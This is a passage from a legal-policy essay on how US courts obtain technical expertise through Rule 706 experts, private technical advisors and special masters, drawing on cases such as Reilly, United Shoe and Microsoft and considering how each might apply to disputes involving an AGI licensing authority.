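Cecil and Willging sent a one-page questionnaire to all 537 active federal district judges, and 431 replied. Eighty-six of them, or 20 percent, had appointed an expert under Rule 706, 45 of them only once. Cecil and Willging estimated about 225 appointments in all from the ranges the judges ticked. Four judges had made ten or more, and the only one with more than twenty routinely used experts when doctors disagreed about asbestos injuries. A search of published opinions at the time found only 58 that mentioned the rule, so opinions alone give a poor idea of how often judges use it. Judges most often appointed doctors in injury cases, engineers in patent and trade-secret cases, and accountants in commercial cases.

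Of the judges who answered the question, 87 percent thought that court-appointed experts would help in at least some kinds of case. When the researchers asked 81 judges why appointments were so rare, 50 said that few cases needed such an unusual step, and 39 mentioned respect for the adversarial system. Fewer mentioned the difficulty of finding a neutral person (14) or paying one (14), learning of the need too late (13), and not knowing the procedure (11).

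Judges' most common explanation for appointing so few experts, that suitable cases are rare, is partly right. More than half of the judges who named suitable types of case mentioned patents, and only 96 of the 9,263 civil cases that ended during or after a trial in the year to June 1990 were patent cases. But of 38 judges who had appointed one expert, 29 said that their latest trial had included technical evidence. The judges thought it was rare for the parties' own experts to leave them unable to decide.

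This reluctance has since appeared in court opinions. Cecil and Willging reported that judges regarded an appointment as "an extraordinary activity" that was appropriate only in rare instances. In 1993, federal courts in New York cited the study and repeated those words as a statement of when a judge should appoint an expert, treating a description of what judges did as a reason to keep doing it. Sidak points out that Rule 706 contains no such limit.

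In the study's best-known result, 51 of 58 judges said the disputed issue had come out in line with the expert's advice. In the two cases that came out differently, the judge had decided on legal grounds that did not depend on the technical question. In the other five, the expert had given no advice or the judge had combined the expert's information with other evidence. In a separate article, the judge in the asbestos cases reported that juries had agreed with his expert 13 times out of 16.

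This doesn't show that the experts decided those 51 cases. Twenty-one of the 51 judges volunteered that the expert's opinion had not been the only or the most important factor. The judges were also describing their own cases from memory and had chosen the experts themselves, and the study had no comparison group of similar cases without a court-appointed expert. The researchers also offered a simpler explanation, which is that judges appoint experts when the evidence is missing or evenly balanced, and almost any competent opinion will then tip the result.

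The survey is also old. The questionnaires went out around January 1988, five years before *Daubert* required judges to screen scientific evidence, a duty that gives them more reason to want help. Cancer Network's *Judges Urged Appoint Their Own Expert Witnesses* later quoted Cecil as saying appointments were still rare but increasing somewhat, though he gave no figure.

Sidak counted reported appointments of neutral economists up to March 2013 and found five, apart from Judge Posner's patent cases and a large antitrust settlement. In one of the five, *Oracle v. Google*, the two sides' damages estimates ranged from zero to $6.1 billion. The count is unreliable because it omits an appointment in a corn syrup price-fixing case that Sidak mentions earlier in the same article, and includes a former magistrate judge appointed to work out legal fees. Even so, a handful of appointments in several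 decades is very few, given that economic evidence is routine in commercial lawsuits.

### The breast implant panel

The largest experiment with Rule 706 involved lawsuits by women who said silicone breast implants had made them ill. Judge Sam Pointer, in Alabama, was handling the early stages of about 27,000 such cases from across the country. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Wars of ‘Expert Witnesses’ May Be Headed for a Truce*, such cases raise two questions, whether the product can cause the injury at all and whether it injured the particular plaintiff. Pointer used the rule to get one set of neutral testimony that every trial court could use on whether silicone could cause disease affecting the whole body.

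Pointer first appointed a selection panel to find the scientists. The four chosen were specialists in epidemiology, immunology, rheumatology and toxicology. In July 1997, they sat with him in Birmingham for three days to hear both sides' experts, as Business Insurance's *Judge Convenes Medical Panel to Assess Breast Implant Claims* (1997) reported. The panel then wrote a report, and the lawyers questioned its members under oath. Pointer had their trial testimony recorded on video so that it would already be on file when each case returned to its home court.

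In late 1998, the panel reported that the evidence did not support a link between implants and the diseases in question. *Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001), an evaluation of the experiment for the Federal Judicial Center, found that independent scientific panels later reached consistent conclusions. This agreement is the best available evidence that a Rule 706 panel got a difficult scientific question right.

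The process took three years. The panel cost about $1 million, and its members' lawyers cost more than that. The scientists needed lawyers because they faced demands for documents, disputes over their personal notes and questions about their contacts with the parties. As an experiment, the judiciary paid for most of the work from its own budget, and the parties paid for some of it. Spread over 27,000 cases, $2 million comes to about $75 each, but it would usually be too expensive for a single case. The private advisors in the separate Oregon implant cases cost about $76,000 in total.

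Checking for conflicts of interest was harder than the organizers had expected. Lawyers for the women asked Pointer to remove one member over his contacts with manufacturers, and to discharge the whole panel, but the panel stayed. Hooper and colleagues concluded that scientists and lawyers seem to have different standards for what counts as a conflict. They recommended requiring candidates to sign a written questionnaire that defines conflicts precisely, applying the same checks to colleagues who help them, and creating a way to report conflicts that arise later. Researchers in a small field often accept money from industry for conferences or studies without thinking of it as taking sides. This is true of AI, where companies fund much of the research and control access to the models.

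By 2001, litigants in federal and state courts were using the panel's report. The panel came too late to inform the terms of the general settlement, which Pointer had approved in October 1995, and this limited its effect on the litigation as a whole. The Gray Sheet's *Global Breast Implant Settlement Science Panel Will Provide Opinions in Opt-Out Cases* reported that the panel would advise on claims by women who had stayed out of the settlement.

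The manufacturers' side welcomed the panel. A spokesman for Dow Corning, an implant maker, told Business Insurance he was confident that the experts would find insufficient evidence of disease, and a New York lawyer said that the panel would know where most scientists stood. A neutral panel can indeed report the state of a field to a court, which is valuable when the field has a settled view that the parties' experts have hidden. It can do much less when specialists are divided, as they are about many risks of advanced AI. Three years would also be far too long for a dispute over one AI model, which would probably be out of date before the panel reported.

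### Judge Posner's economist

Richard Posner, an appeals judge who sometimes conducted trials, supported Rule 706 more strongly than any other judge. In 2012, he nominated Sidak as the neutral expert on damages in two patent cases, and the results were very different.

The first was Apple's lawsuit against Motorola over smartphone patents. Posner nominated Sidak two months after taking over the case but more than thirteen months after it had begun. Three days later, Apple objected in a five-page letter that Sidak had publicly taken positions against its arguments and had written articles with Motorola's own expert. Posner said he was confident that Sidak would be unbiased but withdrew the nomination. He then told the parties' experts to nominate two people together, and threatened to question the experts and lawyers in court if they failed. The parties found an expert, who never filed a report.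 Posner ruled both sides' damages testimony inadmissible, noting that their figures differed by a factor of 140, and dismissed the case.

Sidak concludes that Apple, perhaps with Motorola, kept the judge from getting the advice he wanted. Sidak is hardly disinterested, and his having written papers with one side's expert seems a good reason to choose someone else. But he is persuasive on the more general point that each side had already built its case by that stage, and neither would knowingly accept an expert likely to undermine it.

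In the second case, brought by Brandeis University against several companies, Posner nominated Sidak early and nobody objected. His instructions required Sidak to serve as an expert "beholden to neither party" and to hold substantive discussions with the judge only in front of the parties' lawyers. Posner would preside over the deposition himself so that the lawyers could not bully the witness. At trial, Sidak would explain his views to the jury in a plain narrative. Each side would pay half. Posner at first exempted him from challenge under *Daubert* but changed this within about two weeks. He was right to do so, because a neutral expert can also use a bad method.

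Sidak and a team of economists worked full-time for about a month. They checked the calculations of the plaintiffs' expert and the two defence experts, and ran statistical tests that none of them had attempted. Sidak filed the 120-page report before the hearing on whether to admit the parties' experts, hoping it would help. Posner's ruling did not mention the report, and Sidak does not know whether the judge used it. He therefore advises judges to appoint an economist as soon as possible after a lawsuit begins, and to say explicitly whether the report is meant to help decide which testimony to admit.

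He also argues that neutral economists would save money, because parties would make less extreme claims and settle sooner. He puts the cost at no more than a tenth of what the parties spend on outside law firms, but he gives no data for this, and he runs a firm that sells economic testimony. The older interviews only partly support his argument. Of the 22 cases in which the judge appointed an expert before trial, only nine settled before the expert had reported or given advice. Threatening to appoint an expert may work better than appointing one. One judge said that when he told the parties how far apart their experts were and raised the possibility of an appointment, they generally reconsidered what their cases were worth.

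### Neutrality, deference and delay

Many judges doubt that a neutral expert exists. One told Cecil and Willging that "to appoint an expert is to decide the case", because the expert will follow personal values. The objection is weakest where others can check the expert's work. An economist with strong opinions about patents, for example, still has to show the calculation, and both sides' experts can look for mistakes in it. In the corn syrup case, Posner acknowledged that the judge and jurors may not fully understand the neutral expert, but wrote that they will at least know the expert has "no axe to grind".

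That reply raises the worry about deference, since people who trust a witness without understanding the testimony are not really checking it. Under the rule, the parties see the expert's findings, can cross-examine the expert and can call their own witnesses. These safeguards probably catch plain mistakes, but they will not help much if the judge cannot tell a good answer under cross-examination from a merely fluent one. Reisinger, in *Court-Appointed Expert Panels*, describes the neutral expert as a reference point for a jury that has heard only biased testimony. This seems the right aim. Deferring to a sound expert leads to better decisions than guessing between two partisans, and the danger is that the court appoints an unsound expert whom nobody in the courtroom can expose.

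Delay looks easier to avoid. In every patent case, one judge orders the lead lawyers to meet before the first planning conference and discuss whether an impartial expert would help. She has never needed to appoint one. Judges who had made several appointments also tended to make them early. But a judge who acts in the first weeks may pay for an expert in a case that would have settled, or pick the wrong specialist because the real disagreement is not yet clear. A sensible compromise is to decide at the start how to select an expert, but to appoint one only after both sides' reports show what they disagree about.

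An AGI authority would be most likely to meet a Rule 706 expert when it had to prove facts at a trial, for example if it sued a company for running a model without a licence. The judge could ask a neutral expert whether the model was the unlicensed one, or have the expert repeat a disputed test. An expert would be less likely if a company challenged a licence refusal, because the court would normally be confined to the administrative record. European experience suggests that the power to appoint experts would not change much by itself. The European Union's courts have this power, but Sidak cites a 2008 study that found only 25 cases in which they had used it. He writes that in competition law these courts mostly review decisions of the European Commission, and would not bring in a neutral economist to second-guess the Commission's analysis.

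## Using a technical advisor who advises the judge in private

A technical advisor can teach the judge in private, which a Rule 706 expert cannot properly do. The advisor joins the judge's staff for a single case, studies the evidence or sits through the trial, and talks to the judge in chambers. In *Reilly v. United States*, Pettine (1988), a federal trial judge, defended his own use of an advisor. He wrote that an advisor may translate technical language, set out what the experts disagree about, relate the disagreement to the wider science, give an opinion on the disputed facts, and run experiments.

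A technical advisor can teach the judge what technical language means, but an advisor who gives an opinion on the disputed facts comes close to deciding the case where the parties can't see it happen. Most of the law on advisors tries to prevent that, but there is little of it. Hess (2001), in *Judges Cooperating with Scientists*, pointed out that federal rules govern expert witnesses and special masters but not advisors, and that appeals courts overturn an appointment only if the judge abused a broad discretion. The rule-makers do not seem to have added rules for advisors since.

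### Where the power comes from

Federal judges trace their power to appoint advisors to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ex parte Peterson* (1920), a dispute over coal bills. The receiver of a coal company sued a customer for $21,014.43. The customer replied that the company had left out payments and discounts, and counterclaimed $9,999.10 for broken contracts. The two sides' accounts listed 298 and 402 items from 123 deliveries over eleven months. The trial judge appointed an auditor to separate the agreed items from the disputed ones, hear witnesses and give an opinion on each disputed item. The receiver objected that this interfered with his right to a jury.

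Justice Brandeis, writing for the majority over three dissents, held that courts have an inherent power, even without a statute, "to provide themselves with appropriate instruments required for the performance of their duties". He reasoned that the auditor's work did not infringe the right to a jury because the jurors would still decide every disputed item, and the parties could call and cross-examine witnesses as freely as if the auditor had never reported.

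*Peterson* gives private advisors less support than later judges have suggested. The auditor in that case heard both sides' witnesses and filed a report that either side could challenge at trial. The case therefore shows that a judge may bring in an outsider without a statute, but not that the outsider's advice may be secret.

Pettine also relied on a much older tradition. In fourteenth-century Valencia, judges of maritime disputes consulted merchants and seafarers. In 1648, the English King's Bench had to decide whether a shipper who had promised to bear all losses except "perils of the sea" was liable for goods that pirates had taken. The judges asked the master of Trinity House, the sea captains' guild. He and some merchants advised them that pirates counted as a peril of the sea, and the shipper won. The advisors in that case were explaining their own trade's customs, and the published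 report records their answer.

Twentieth-century American judges disagreed about whether technical experts should advise them in private. Judge Coleman of Maryland, who thought technical help was desirable in 15 percent of his patent cases, put his experts on the witness stand for both sides to question. Judge Fee of Oregon used similar experts but did not let them testify.

### The *Reilly* case

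Heather Reilly was born at a Navy hospital in Rhode Island in December 1984 with severe brain damage. Her heart rate had dropped sharply during labor, and the doctor had delayed the delivery instead of operating at once. The government admitted fault, so the trial, which Pettine held without a jury, was about damages.

One of the items he had to value was the income she would have earned. An economist had to assume how much she would have been paid each year from 2007, when she would have started work, and how many years she would have worked. The economist then had to discount each year's pay to the smaller sum that would grow to that amount if invested now. The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The family's experts gave her 48 working years, while the government's expert, using federal statistics on women's careers, gave her 28. Pettine wrote that he had no training in economics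 and needed a guide.

In February 1987, while the trial was suspended, the judge asked the judiciary's administrators in Washington for permission to spend up to $1,000 on a consultant. He did not tell the lawyers. The first economist he called was Feldman of Brown University. After hearing a short description of the case, Feldman asked whether the child was Heather Reilly, because her parents' lawyer had already spoken to him about her. The judge got the names of some other professors and ended the call. A second economist declined, and a third, Arthur Mead of the University of Rhode Island, accepted.

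The government learned of the calls by accident, when one of its lawyers telephoned Feldman before some further hearings and Feldman mentioned that Pettine had called him too. The lawyer asked for a meeting, and on 10 April 1987 Pettine told both sides about his calls and said that he intended to hire an economist as his advisor. The advisor would be like a law clerk with whom he could have a "freewheeling discussion". If their talks produced an idea from outside the briefs that he wanted to use, he would tell the lawyers, who could then question the advisor. The head of the local federal prosecutors' office replied, "Sure. We were thinking the same way." Pettine did not name Mead, and nobody asked who the advisor would be.

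Pettine met Mead twice, briefly, and gave him no written instructions. In July, Pettine awarded $11,037,964, of which $1,104,641 was for lost earnings and most of the rest was for future care. In December, the government added a complaint about the advisor to its request for a new trial. Pettine refused the request, and the government appealed.

Selya (1988), writing for the appeals court in *Reilly v. United States*, rejected all the government's objections to Mead. The government argued that Pettine should have followed Rule 706. Selya replied that the rule covers only expert witnesses and that its provisions for depositions and cross-examination have little relevance to someone who gives no evidence. The government also said that the case did not justify an advisor. Selya agreed that suitable cases should be "hen's-teeth rare" but thought this was one, because the judge had to project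 costs over 70 years, the family's experts disagreed among themselves on some points, and the government's own evidence on damages was feeble.

The government's third objection was that Mead had in effect decided the case. Selya found that Pettine had rejected the government's earnings figure because its expert's testimony lacked an adequate basis, not because of anything Mead had supplied. Finally, the government complained that it had received no procedural protection. This argument failed because the government had known of the plan since April, had asked for no safeguards and had objected only after the judge ruled against it. The court did reduce the award to $10 million, but only because the parents had asked for no more than that in their original claim to the Navy.

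It is reasonable to refuse a new trial to a party that waited to see whether it would win. But the appeals court knew what had happened in the two private meetings only from the judge whose conduct was in question, and it declared "complete confidence" in his account. The published accounts do not quite match on whether Mead wrote a report. The appeals court, in answering the objection that he had not, treated it as true. Pettine's ruling says that he asked Mead for a memorandum analyzing the facts and suggesting remedies, and that Mead resigned after submitting it. Pettine was comparing his case with an earlier one in that passage and may have exaggerated the resemblance. If the memorandum existed, the government apparently never saw it.

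### Neither a witness nor a judge

*Reilly* remains the usual starting point for the limits on advisors. An advisor is neither a witness nor a judge, and so may not add evidence or decide any part of the case. The Constitution would not allow a federal judge to hand over the power to decide in any event. The judge also may not ask an advisor for advice on the law or send one to look for facts outside the evidence. The advisor's role is therefore to be a "sounding board" who helps the judge to understand the vocabulary and theory in the testimony and to think through the technical problems.

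This is narrower than Pettine's list. An experiment produces new evidence, so an advisor who ran one would break Selya's rules. It is less clear whether an advisor may give an opinion on the disputed facts. Selya thought an advisor could properly help a judge reconcile two experts who took opposite positions, but an advisor would find it difficult to do that for long without revealing which expert they believed.

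Suppose an AGI authority sued a company for running an unlicensed model, and the company replied that the model was only a retrained copy of a licensed one. An advisor could explain what retraining changes inside a model, and why one expert compared the two systems' internal settings while the other compared their answers. The judge would still have to decide from the testimony whether this model was a copy.

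### The economist in Judge Wyzanski's chambers

The earlier case Pettine had in mind was *United States v. United Shoe Machinery Corp.* (1953), an antitrust suit against a company with about three-quarters of the American market for shoemaking machines. After two years of pretrial proceedings, Judge Charles Wyzanski of Massachusetts decided he needed an economist and hired Carl Kaysen, a young assistant professor at Harvard, as his law clerk. Ginsburg reports that Kaysen reviewed the transcripts and exhibits and discussed the trial with the judge two or three times a week.

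At the end, Kaysen wrote a memorandum that analyzed the evidence and suggested remedies. According to Pettine, Wyzanski used it like the parties' briefs but did not let the parties read it. After Kaysen resigned, Wyzanski also sent him a draft of the findings and the decree for comment. The Supreme Court affirmed the result in 1954, and Pettine took this as implicit approval of the method. That reading is generous, because the Court's opinion was only a few sentences long and did not discuss Kaysen.

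Kaysen published a book on the case in 1956, too late for the parties to answer his analysis in court. *The Best and the Brightest* (Langlois 2010), a critical blog post by an economist, calls Kaysen's view of the case a key example of the "inhospitality tradition", the habit of assuming that any contract economists do not understand must restrict competition. United Shoe leased its machines on long terms instead of selling them, and repaired them without a separate charge. Its lawyers might have asked Kaysen in court whether this was simply a sensible way to supply complicated equipment. He might have had a good reply, and Langlois does not show that the judgment was wrong, but no one on the company's side could test the economics that the judge was hearing several times a week.

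Wyzanski changed his mind and concluded that it would have been better for an independent expert to confer with each side in the other's presence, give both sides a report and face cross-examination. Rule 706 later provided a similar procedure.

### Comparing an advisor with a book or a law clerk

When United Shoe objected to Kaysen during the trial, Wyzanski answered that he did not have to notify the lawyers when he read a book on economics. Ginsburg calls this a powerful point but thinks the comparison fails, because the author of a book knows nothing about the case and cannot suggest who should win it. A book is also public, so if a judge relies on it in an opinion, the losing side can look up the passage and argue on appeal that the judge misunderstood it.

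Under the American Bar Association's Model Code of Judicial Conduct, which most American codes draw on, judges must not investigate the facts of a case themselves. A judge can study how economists define a market, but should not look up the defendant's market share.

The comparison with a law clerk is stronger. Clerks discuss cases with their judges privately every day, some of them have science degrees, and nobody cross-examines them. The same code generally forbids ex parte communications but lets judges consult court staff if they try to avoid receiving facts from outside the record. That is one reason for judges to treat an advisor as staff, as Pettine did. Ginsburg replies that when a clerk influences a judge too much, the judge has slipped, whereas a judge hires an expert in order to be influenced. The distinction is not quite that clear, because a judge with many patent cases who hires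 an engineer as a clerk also wants to be influenced.

An important difference between a technical advisor and a law clerk is how the judge chooses them. A judge usually hires a clerk for a year or two of mixed cases, most of them not yet known, but picks an advisor for one dispute after it has begun. In a divided field, that choice can determine which side's assumptions seem normal to the judge. For example, one honest AI researcher may think that safety tests exaggerate the danger of current models, while another thinks the tests miss much of it. They would teach a judge differently from the same evidence.

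A practical test for private advice is whether any competent specialist would give the judge the same explanation. If so, the advisor is supplying textbook knowledge, and privacy does little harm. Otherwise the advice is an argument, and the parties should hear it.

### Safeguards

Selya recommended several precautions for later cases. Before the appointment, the judge should tell the parties who the advisor will be and let them object on grounds such as bias or inexperience. The advisor should have a written job description, or spoken instructions that the judge gives on the record with all the lawyers present. At the end, the advisor should swear in an affidavit to having followed the instructions. Selya warned that the court would reverse a decision if the safeguards were wholly inadequate. He did not want a written report in every case, because the judge and the advisor need to talk frankly.

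Judges elsewhere have asked for more precautions. In *Association of Mexican-American Educators v. California* (2000), teachers' groups claimed that the state's skills test for teachers was discriminatory. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the trial judge's use of an advisor on testing. Judge Tashima, dissenting in part, thought the trial judge had taken too few precautions. He wanted an open selection process that dealt with any claims of bias, a written definition of the advisor's duties, and a clear instruction not to use information from outside the record. He also wanted either a report or a record of the private conversations, so that the parties could learn what the advisor had said.

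The Federal Circuit used the list in Tashima's dissent as its guide in *TechSearch v. Intel* (2002), a dispute over a patent on processors that could run instructions written for another kind of chip. The court had to apply Ninth Circuit law, and it upheld the advisor's appointment.

Tashima's last requirement goes beyond Selya's affidavit and is more useful. An affidavit shows only that the advisor believes he or she obeyed the instructions. It would help more if it also listed everything the advisor had read for the case, because the parties could then look for material from outside the evidence. Selya is right to worry about frankness, since a judge might not ask elementary questions if the losing side could read them later. The judge could keep the questions private by sending both sides only a short summary of what the advisor explained, for them to correct.

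Courts have also had to clarify when a judge may talk to an expert alone. In *FTC v. Enforma Natural Products* (2004), the Ninth Circuit set aside an injunction against a seller of weight-loss products, partly because the trial court had not made clear whether its appointed expert was an advisor or a witness, whom the company could cross-examine. In *United States v. Craven* (2001), the appeals court that had decided *Reilly* set aside a criminal sentence because the trial judge had spoken privately with a court-appointed expert. It held that this deprived the prosecution of a "realistic opportunity" to challenge the expert's conclusions. The order appointing an expert should therefore state whether the expert is a witness or an advisor, and the judge should treat the expert accordingly.

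Notice also protects the judge. In *In re Kensington International* (2004), another appeals court removed a trial judge from three large asbestos bankruptcies that he had supervised for more than two years. It did so because two of his five advisors also represented people with future asbestos claims in a different bankruptcy, which gave them an interest in how he ruled. The court did not find that the judge himself was biased. A proper check before he appointed the advisors could have saved the parties a great deal of time and money.

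Judge Robert Jones of Oregon made the most careful use of advisors, and also the least private, in *Hall v. Baxter Healthcare* (1996). He had to decide whether the scientific evidence against silicone breast implants was reliable enough for a jury to hear. He appointed four advisors, specialists in epidemiology, rheumatology, immunology and polymer chemistry. He chose not to make them Rule 706 experts because he did not want them to face depositions and testify at later trials. The advisors sat with him through four days of hearings and questioned the parties' experts. They then wrote reports, which Jones gave to both sides, and he let both sides question the advisors about them. He excluded the plaintiffs' evidence that implants caused disease throughout the body, but postponed the effect of his ruling until the national Rule 706 panel had reported.

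The panel later reached much the same view of the science. Jones's advisors cost far less because they worked for a few months on one ruling and did not have to testify around the country. For a technical dispute before a single judge, his procedure seems better than an advisor who works entirely in private or a full Rule 706 panel.

None of these safeguards is a national rule. Hess suggested that appeals courts could require them everywhere, that Congress could pass a law modelled on Rule 706, or that judges could restrain themselves. A written rule seems best, because at present a judge who has never used an advisor may learn what was expected only when a party appeals.

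In disputes about advanced AI, judges would have a new excuse for taking advice in private, since an authority's test files might contain instructions for making a pathogen. That would justify excluding the public from the courtroom, but not the authority and the company, which would usually have seen the files already. The judge could close the hearing and let lawyers with security clearance listen to the advisor.

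### How misuse shows

Lawyers who suspect that an advisor went too far can check each technical statement in the judge's opinion against the evidence. A figure, study or line of reasoning that neither side offered is the clearest sign of misuse. In *Reilly*, the witnesses gave Heather either 48 or 28 working years, and Pettine chose 48. If he had chosen 41 and cited a theory of women's employment that nobody had mentioned in court, the government would have had good reason to ask where it came from.

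This method can expose new evidence but easily miss an advisor's influence. Pettine could have written the same opinion, citing the same witnesses, if Mead had privately told him that the family's economists were right. Selya's finding that the decision rested on the parties' evidence therefore does less to rule out such influence than it seems to. Weaker signs may include a technical term that no witness used, or an opinion that accepts an expert's conclusion for a better reason than the expert gave, though a judge could also think of that reason unaided.

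Pettine's promise to tell the lawyers about any new idea he wanted to use would do more than a search of the finished opinion, because the parties could respond before he ruled. But the promise works only if the judge notices which ideas are new. After several hours of conversation with an advisor who teaches well, a judge may no longer know which ideas came from the advisor and which from the witnesses.

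## Referring technical questions to a special master

A special master has more power than a Rule 706 expert or a technical advisor. Under Rule 53, a master can hold hearings, put witnesses under oath, rule on evidence and recommend findings of fact to the judge. The auditor who sorted the coal bills in *Ex parte Peterson* did a similar job before the rule existed. A judge who cannot follow a dispute between toxicologists could in principle refer it to a master who understands toxicology. But the parties are entitled to a judge's decision, and appeals courts have overturned references that left too much of that decision to a master.

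### Appointing a master

Under Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a master may perform any duties the parties consent to. Without their consent, a master may hold trial proceedings and recommend findings only on issues that the judge will decide without a jury, and only because of "some exceptional condition", an accounting or a difficult calculation of damages. For work before or after the trial, it is enough that no judge or magistrate judge (a junior federal judge who assists the others) can deal with the matter effectively and in time. Farrell's *Special Masters*, an early chapter of the judges' reference manual, describes a typical example of such work from the lawsuits over Agent Orange, the herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam. The master ruled on disputes over four million documents, including 2,000 claims that a document was privileged.

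Before appointing a master, the judge must notify the parties and hear them, and any party may suggest candidates. According to OpenJurist's *28 USC Appendix Rule 53*, the order of appointment must state the master's duties, the limits on them, when the master may talk privately to the judge or a party, what materials to file as a record, how the judge will review the work, and the terms of pay. ACAN (2023), an association of people who do this work, infers from the hearing requirement that a judge may appoint a master even if the parties object. A master may not have a tie to the case that would disqualify a judge, unless the parties and the judge agree to overlook it.

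Farrell drew on the Federal Judicial Center's 1992 and 1993 interviews with twelve experienced masters and the judges who had appointed them. The sample was small and not representative. Most of the masters thought they needed to discuss schedules and strategy with the judge in private, but several judges were uneasy about this. Most of the judges met their master less than once a month, and one would communicate only through monthly letters that also went to the parties. Farrell thought private contact was inappropriate when the master was to recommend findings, because the judge would later have to review them and might already have heard things that were not in the record. She was less concerned about private contact with a master who only taught the judge, provided the master gave no personal opinion on the disputed facts.

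The judge sets the master's fee. The parties pay it, or it comes out of a fund at stake in the case, as the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Masters—United States* explains. Farrell describes a case in which the losing institution, which had to pay the whole bill, put the master on its regular payroll. She thought this might make the master look partial. ACAN adds that sovereign immunity, which protects the government from being sued or charged without its consent, may stop a court from billing a government party. If a court could not charge an AGI authority, the company on the other side might have to pay the whole fee, and the authority could then complain that its opponent was paying the person who found the facts.

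After the master reports, the parties normally have three weeks to object. The judge must decide de novo every objection to a finding of fact or a conclusion of law, though the parties can agree, with the judge's consent, to a less strict review of the facts. Before the 2003 revision of Rule 53, a judge sitting without a jury had to accept the master's findings of fact unless they were "clearly erroneous", which in practice made many of them nearly final.

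The present rule protects the parties better, but it is awkward for a judge who appointed the master because the science was too hard. If the losing side objects to the central finding, the judge must decide the same question. The task is easier by then, because the judge has a reasoned report and specific objections instead of just transcripts, and need not recall the witnesses. But a judge who still can't follow the dispute will probably adopt the report, making the de novo review a formality.

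### Powers that an expert witness does not have

Unlike a Rule 706 expert, a master can order a party to produce documents, summon a reluctant witness, and decide whether a study is admissible. A master can also spend more time on a technical question than a trial court can, and Farrell suggested that masters might hold the hearings on scientific reliability that *Daubert* had just made necessary. In one case before *Daubert*, a judge needed five days of hearings to assess a single expert's use of epidemiology.

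Masters can also investigate in person. In a lawsuit over Puerto Rico's prisons, the master toured the prisons with experts, talked to prisoners and staff, and made findings about medical care in them. When a party objected to a finding, the judge heard evidence on that point afresh. Almost all the masters the Center interviewed worked informally in some way, and many held no formal hearings, which they thought slow, expensive and bad for their relations with the parties. Some sent the parties a draft of their findings for correction before reporting to the judge.

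A master need not be a scientist, and judges mostly chose people they knew and trusted, such as retired judges and law professors. In a Florida prison case, though, the judge appointed a physician, who had already testified in the same lawsuit as an expert witness, to survey the prison health system. In a suit by 5,600 workers who had lost their jobs in plant closures, the master needed a statistical method called multiple regression to divide a settlement among people with different pension rights and earnings. Masters who lacked such skills usually hired experts to supply them. A judge who appoints a lawyer as master may therefore only pass the problem of understanding the science to another generalist, though one with more time.

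### Judge La Buy and the shoe-repair cases

The leading decision on what a judge may refer arose from two antitrust suits in Chicago. In one, 87 owners of independent shoe-repair shops accused manufacturers, wholesalers and retail chains of fixing the price of supplies. Six wholesalers brought the other. Judge Walter La Buy had handled the cases since 1950 and said he could not remember hearing so many motions in any other. In February 1955, the shopkeepers' lawyers told him their trial would take six weeks. He asked whether the parties would agree to a master, and they ignored the question. The next day, without being asked, he referred all of both cases to a master, a practising lawyer, and gave his congested calendar as the exceptional condition justifying the referral. All the parties objected.

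In *La Buy v. Howes Leather Co.* (1957), five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an appeals court's order that a trial judge take back cases he had referred to a master. Justice Clark called the references "little less than an abdication of the judicial function". He wrote that masters exist to help a judge with particular duties, not to displace the court. Neither a crowded calendar nor a long trial justified the references. Most calendars were crowded, so accepting that reason would make references the rule. The Court accepted that a master might calculate each shop's damages after the judge had decided who was liable, since that was mostly bookkeeping. The four dissenters objected that the appeals court had intervened before the cases ended.

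La Buy had also argued that the cases were unusually complex. The Court answered that most antitrust litigation is complex, and that complexity was "an impelling reason for trial before a regular, experienced trial judge" instead of a temporary substitute with little experience of judging.

That answer fits the shoe-repair cases well. They were hard because of their tangled commercial facts and antitrust law, which La Buy knew better than any substitute could. It fits a scientific dispute less well, because years on the bench don't teach a judge to tell whether a laboratory test was properly controlled. Farrell thought it unclear whether highly technical evidence could by itself be an exceptional condition. The committee that revised the rule in 1983 had noted that masters could be useful where a case needed special expertise, and judges had sometimes cited technical evidence as one of several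 reasons for appointing a master. In a suit over a chemical waste site, the judge cited the danger to public health, the volume of scientific data and the presence of 250 parties. A federal appeals court was stricter in 1993, when it removed a master from an asbestos case because the trial judge had offered little justification beyond the number of documents and the complexity of such litigation.

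### Lawrence Lessig and the Microsoft decree

The best-known case in which a federal judge had to give up a special master involved Microsoft. In a binding settlement with the government, the company had promised not to make computer manufacturers take another product as a condition of licensing Windows, though it could still develop "integrated products". In 1997 the Justice Department complained that Microsoft was forcing manufacturers to install its web browser, Internet Explorer, with Windows 95. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson thought the promise was too ambiguous to punish Microsoft for breaking it, but he kept the case open to decide what it meant. He appointed Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who wrote about the internet, to supervise the exchange of evidence and propose findings of fact and conclusions of law.

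The judge had not consulted the parties about the appointment. Microsoft (1997) cited several of Lessig's writings to argue that the parties should be able to examine a candidate's possible biases before an appointment. The U.S. Department of Justice defended the choice, saying that Lessig knew both law and technology and that a purely technical expert would be no use in supervising fast and complicated discovery. On 2 February 1998, the appeals court suspended the proceedings before Lessig (Microsoft, 1998).

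In June 1998, in *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation*, the D.C. Circuit ended the reference. The government argued that Lessig was only supervising a remedy, which masters often do. Judge Williams replied that the parties still disagreed about their rights, so there was nothing yet to supervise. The government also argued that Jackson would review the findings de novo. The court found no such promise in his order and thought one would not have helped under the rule as it then stood.

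Williams repeated the Supreme Court's answer on complexity and added that the settlement was written in plain English. Any doubt about its meaning came from uncertainty about what the two sides had intended, as in an ordinary contract dispute. Applying it took no expertise either, because the court read it to forbid only a "purely artificial" joining of two products and otherwise left design choices to the company. If technical questions did arise, Jackson could appoint an expert under Rule 706, whom both sides could cross-examine. Williams thought this far better than a "vice-judge" appointed without notice.

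The court's choice of legal test had partly removed the need for an expert. It rejected an alternative that would have weighed the technical benefits of combining the products against the evidence that they belonged to separate markets, partly because judges are badly equipped to assess the design of high-tech products. Judge Wald, who had worked through the coal-plant record seventeen years earlier, was on the panel and thought the majority's test too easy for Microsoft to pass, but she agreed that Lessig should be removed. A court can often reduce its need for expertise by reading a statute in a way that gives it an easier question to decide, though it may then leave unanswered the question Congress had in mind.

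Rule 53 has changed since both rulings. Courts now normally review a master's findings de novo, and the drafters deleted the words that made a reference "the exception and not the rule". But they still required an exceptional condition for a master to hear trial issues without the parties' consent, so a judge who cited only the difficulty of the science would still be taking a risk.

### Why the judge must make the decision

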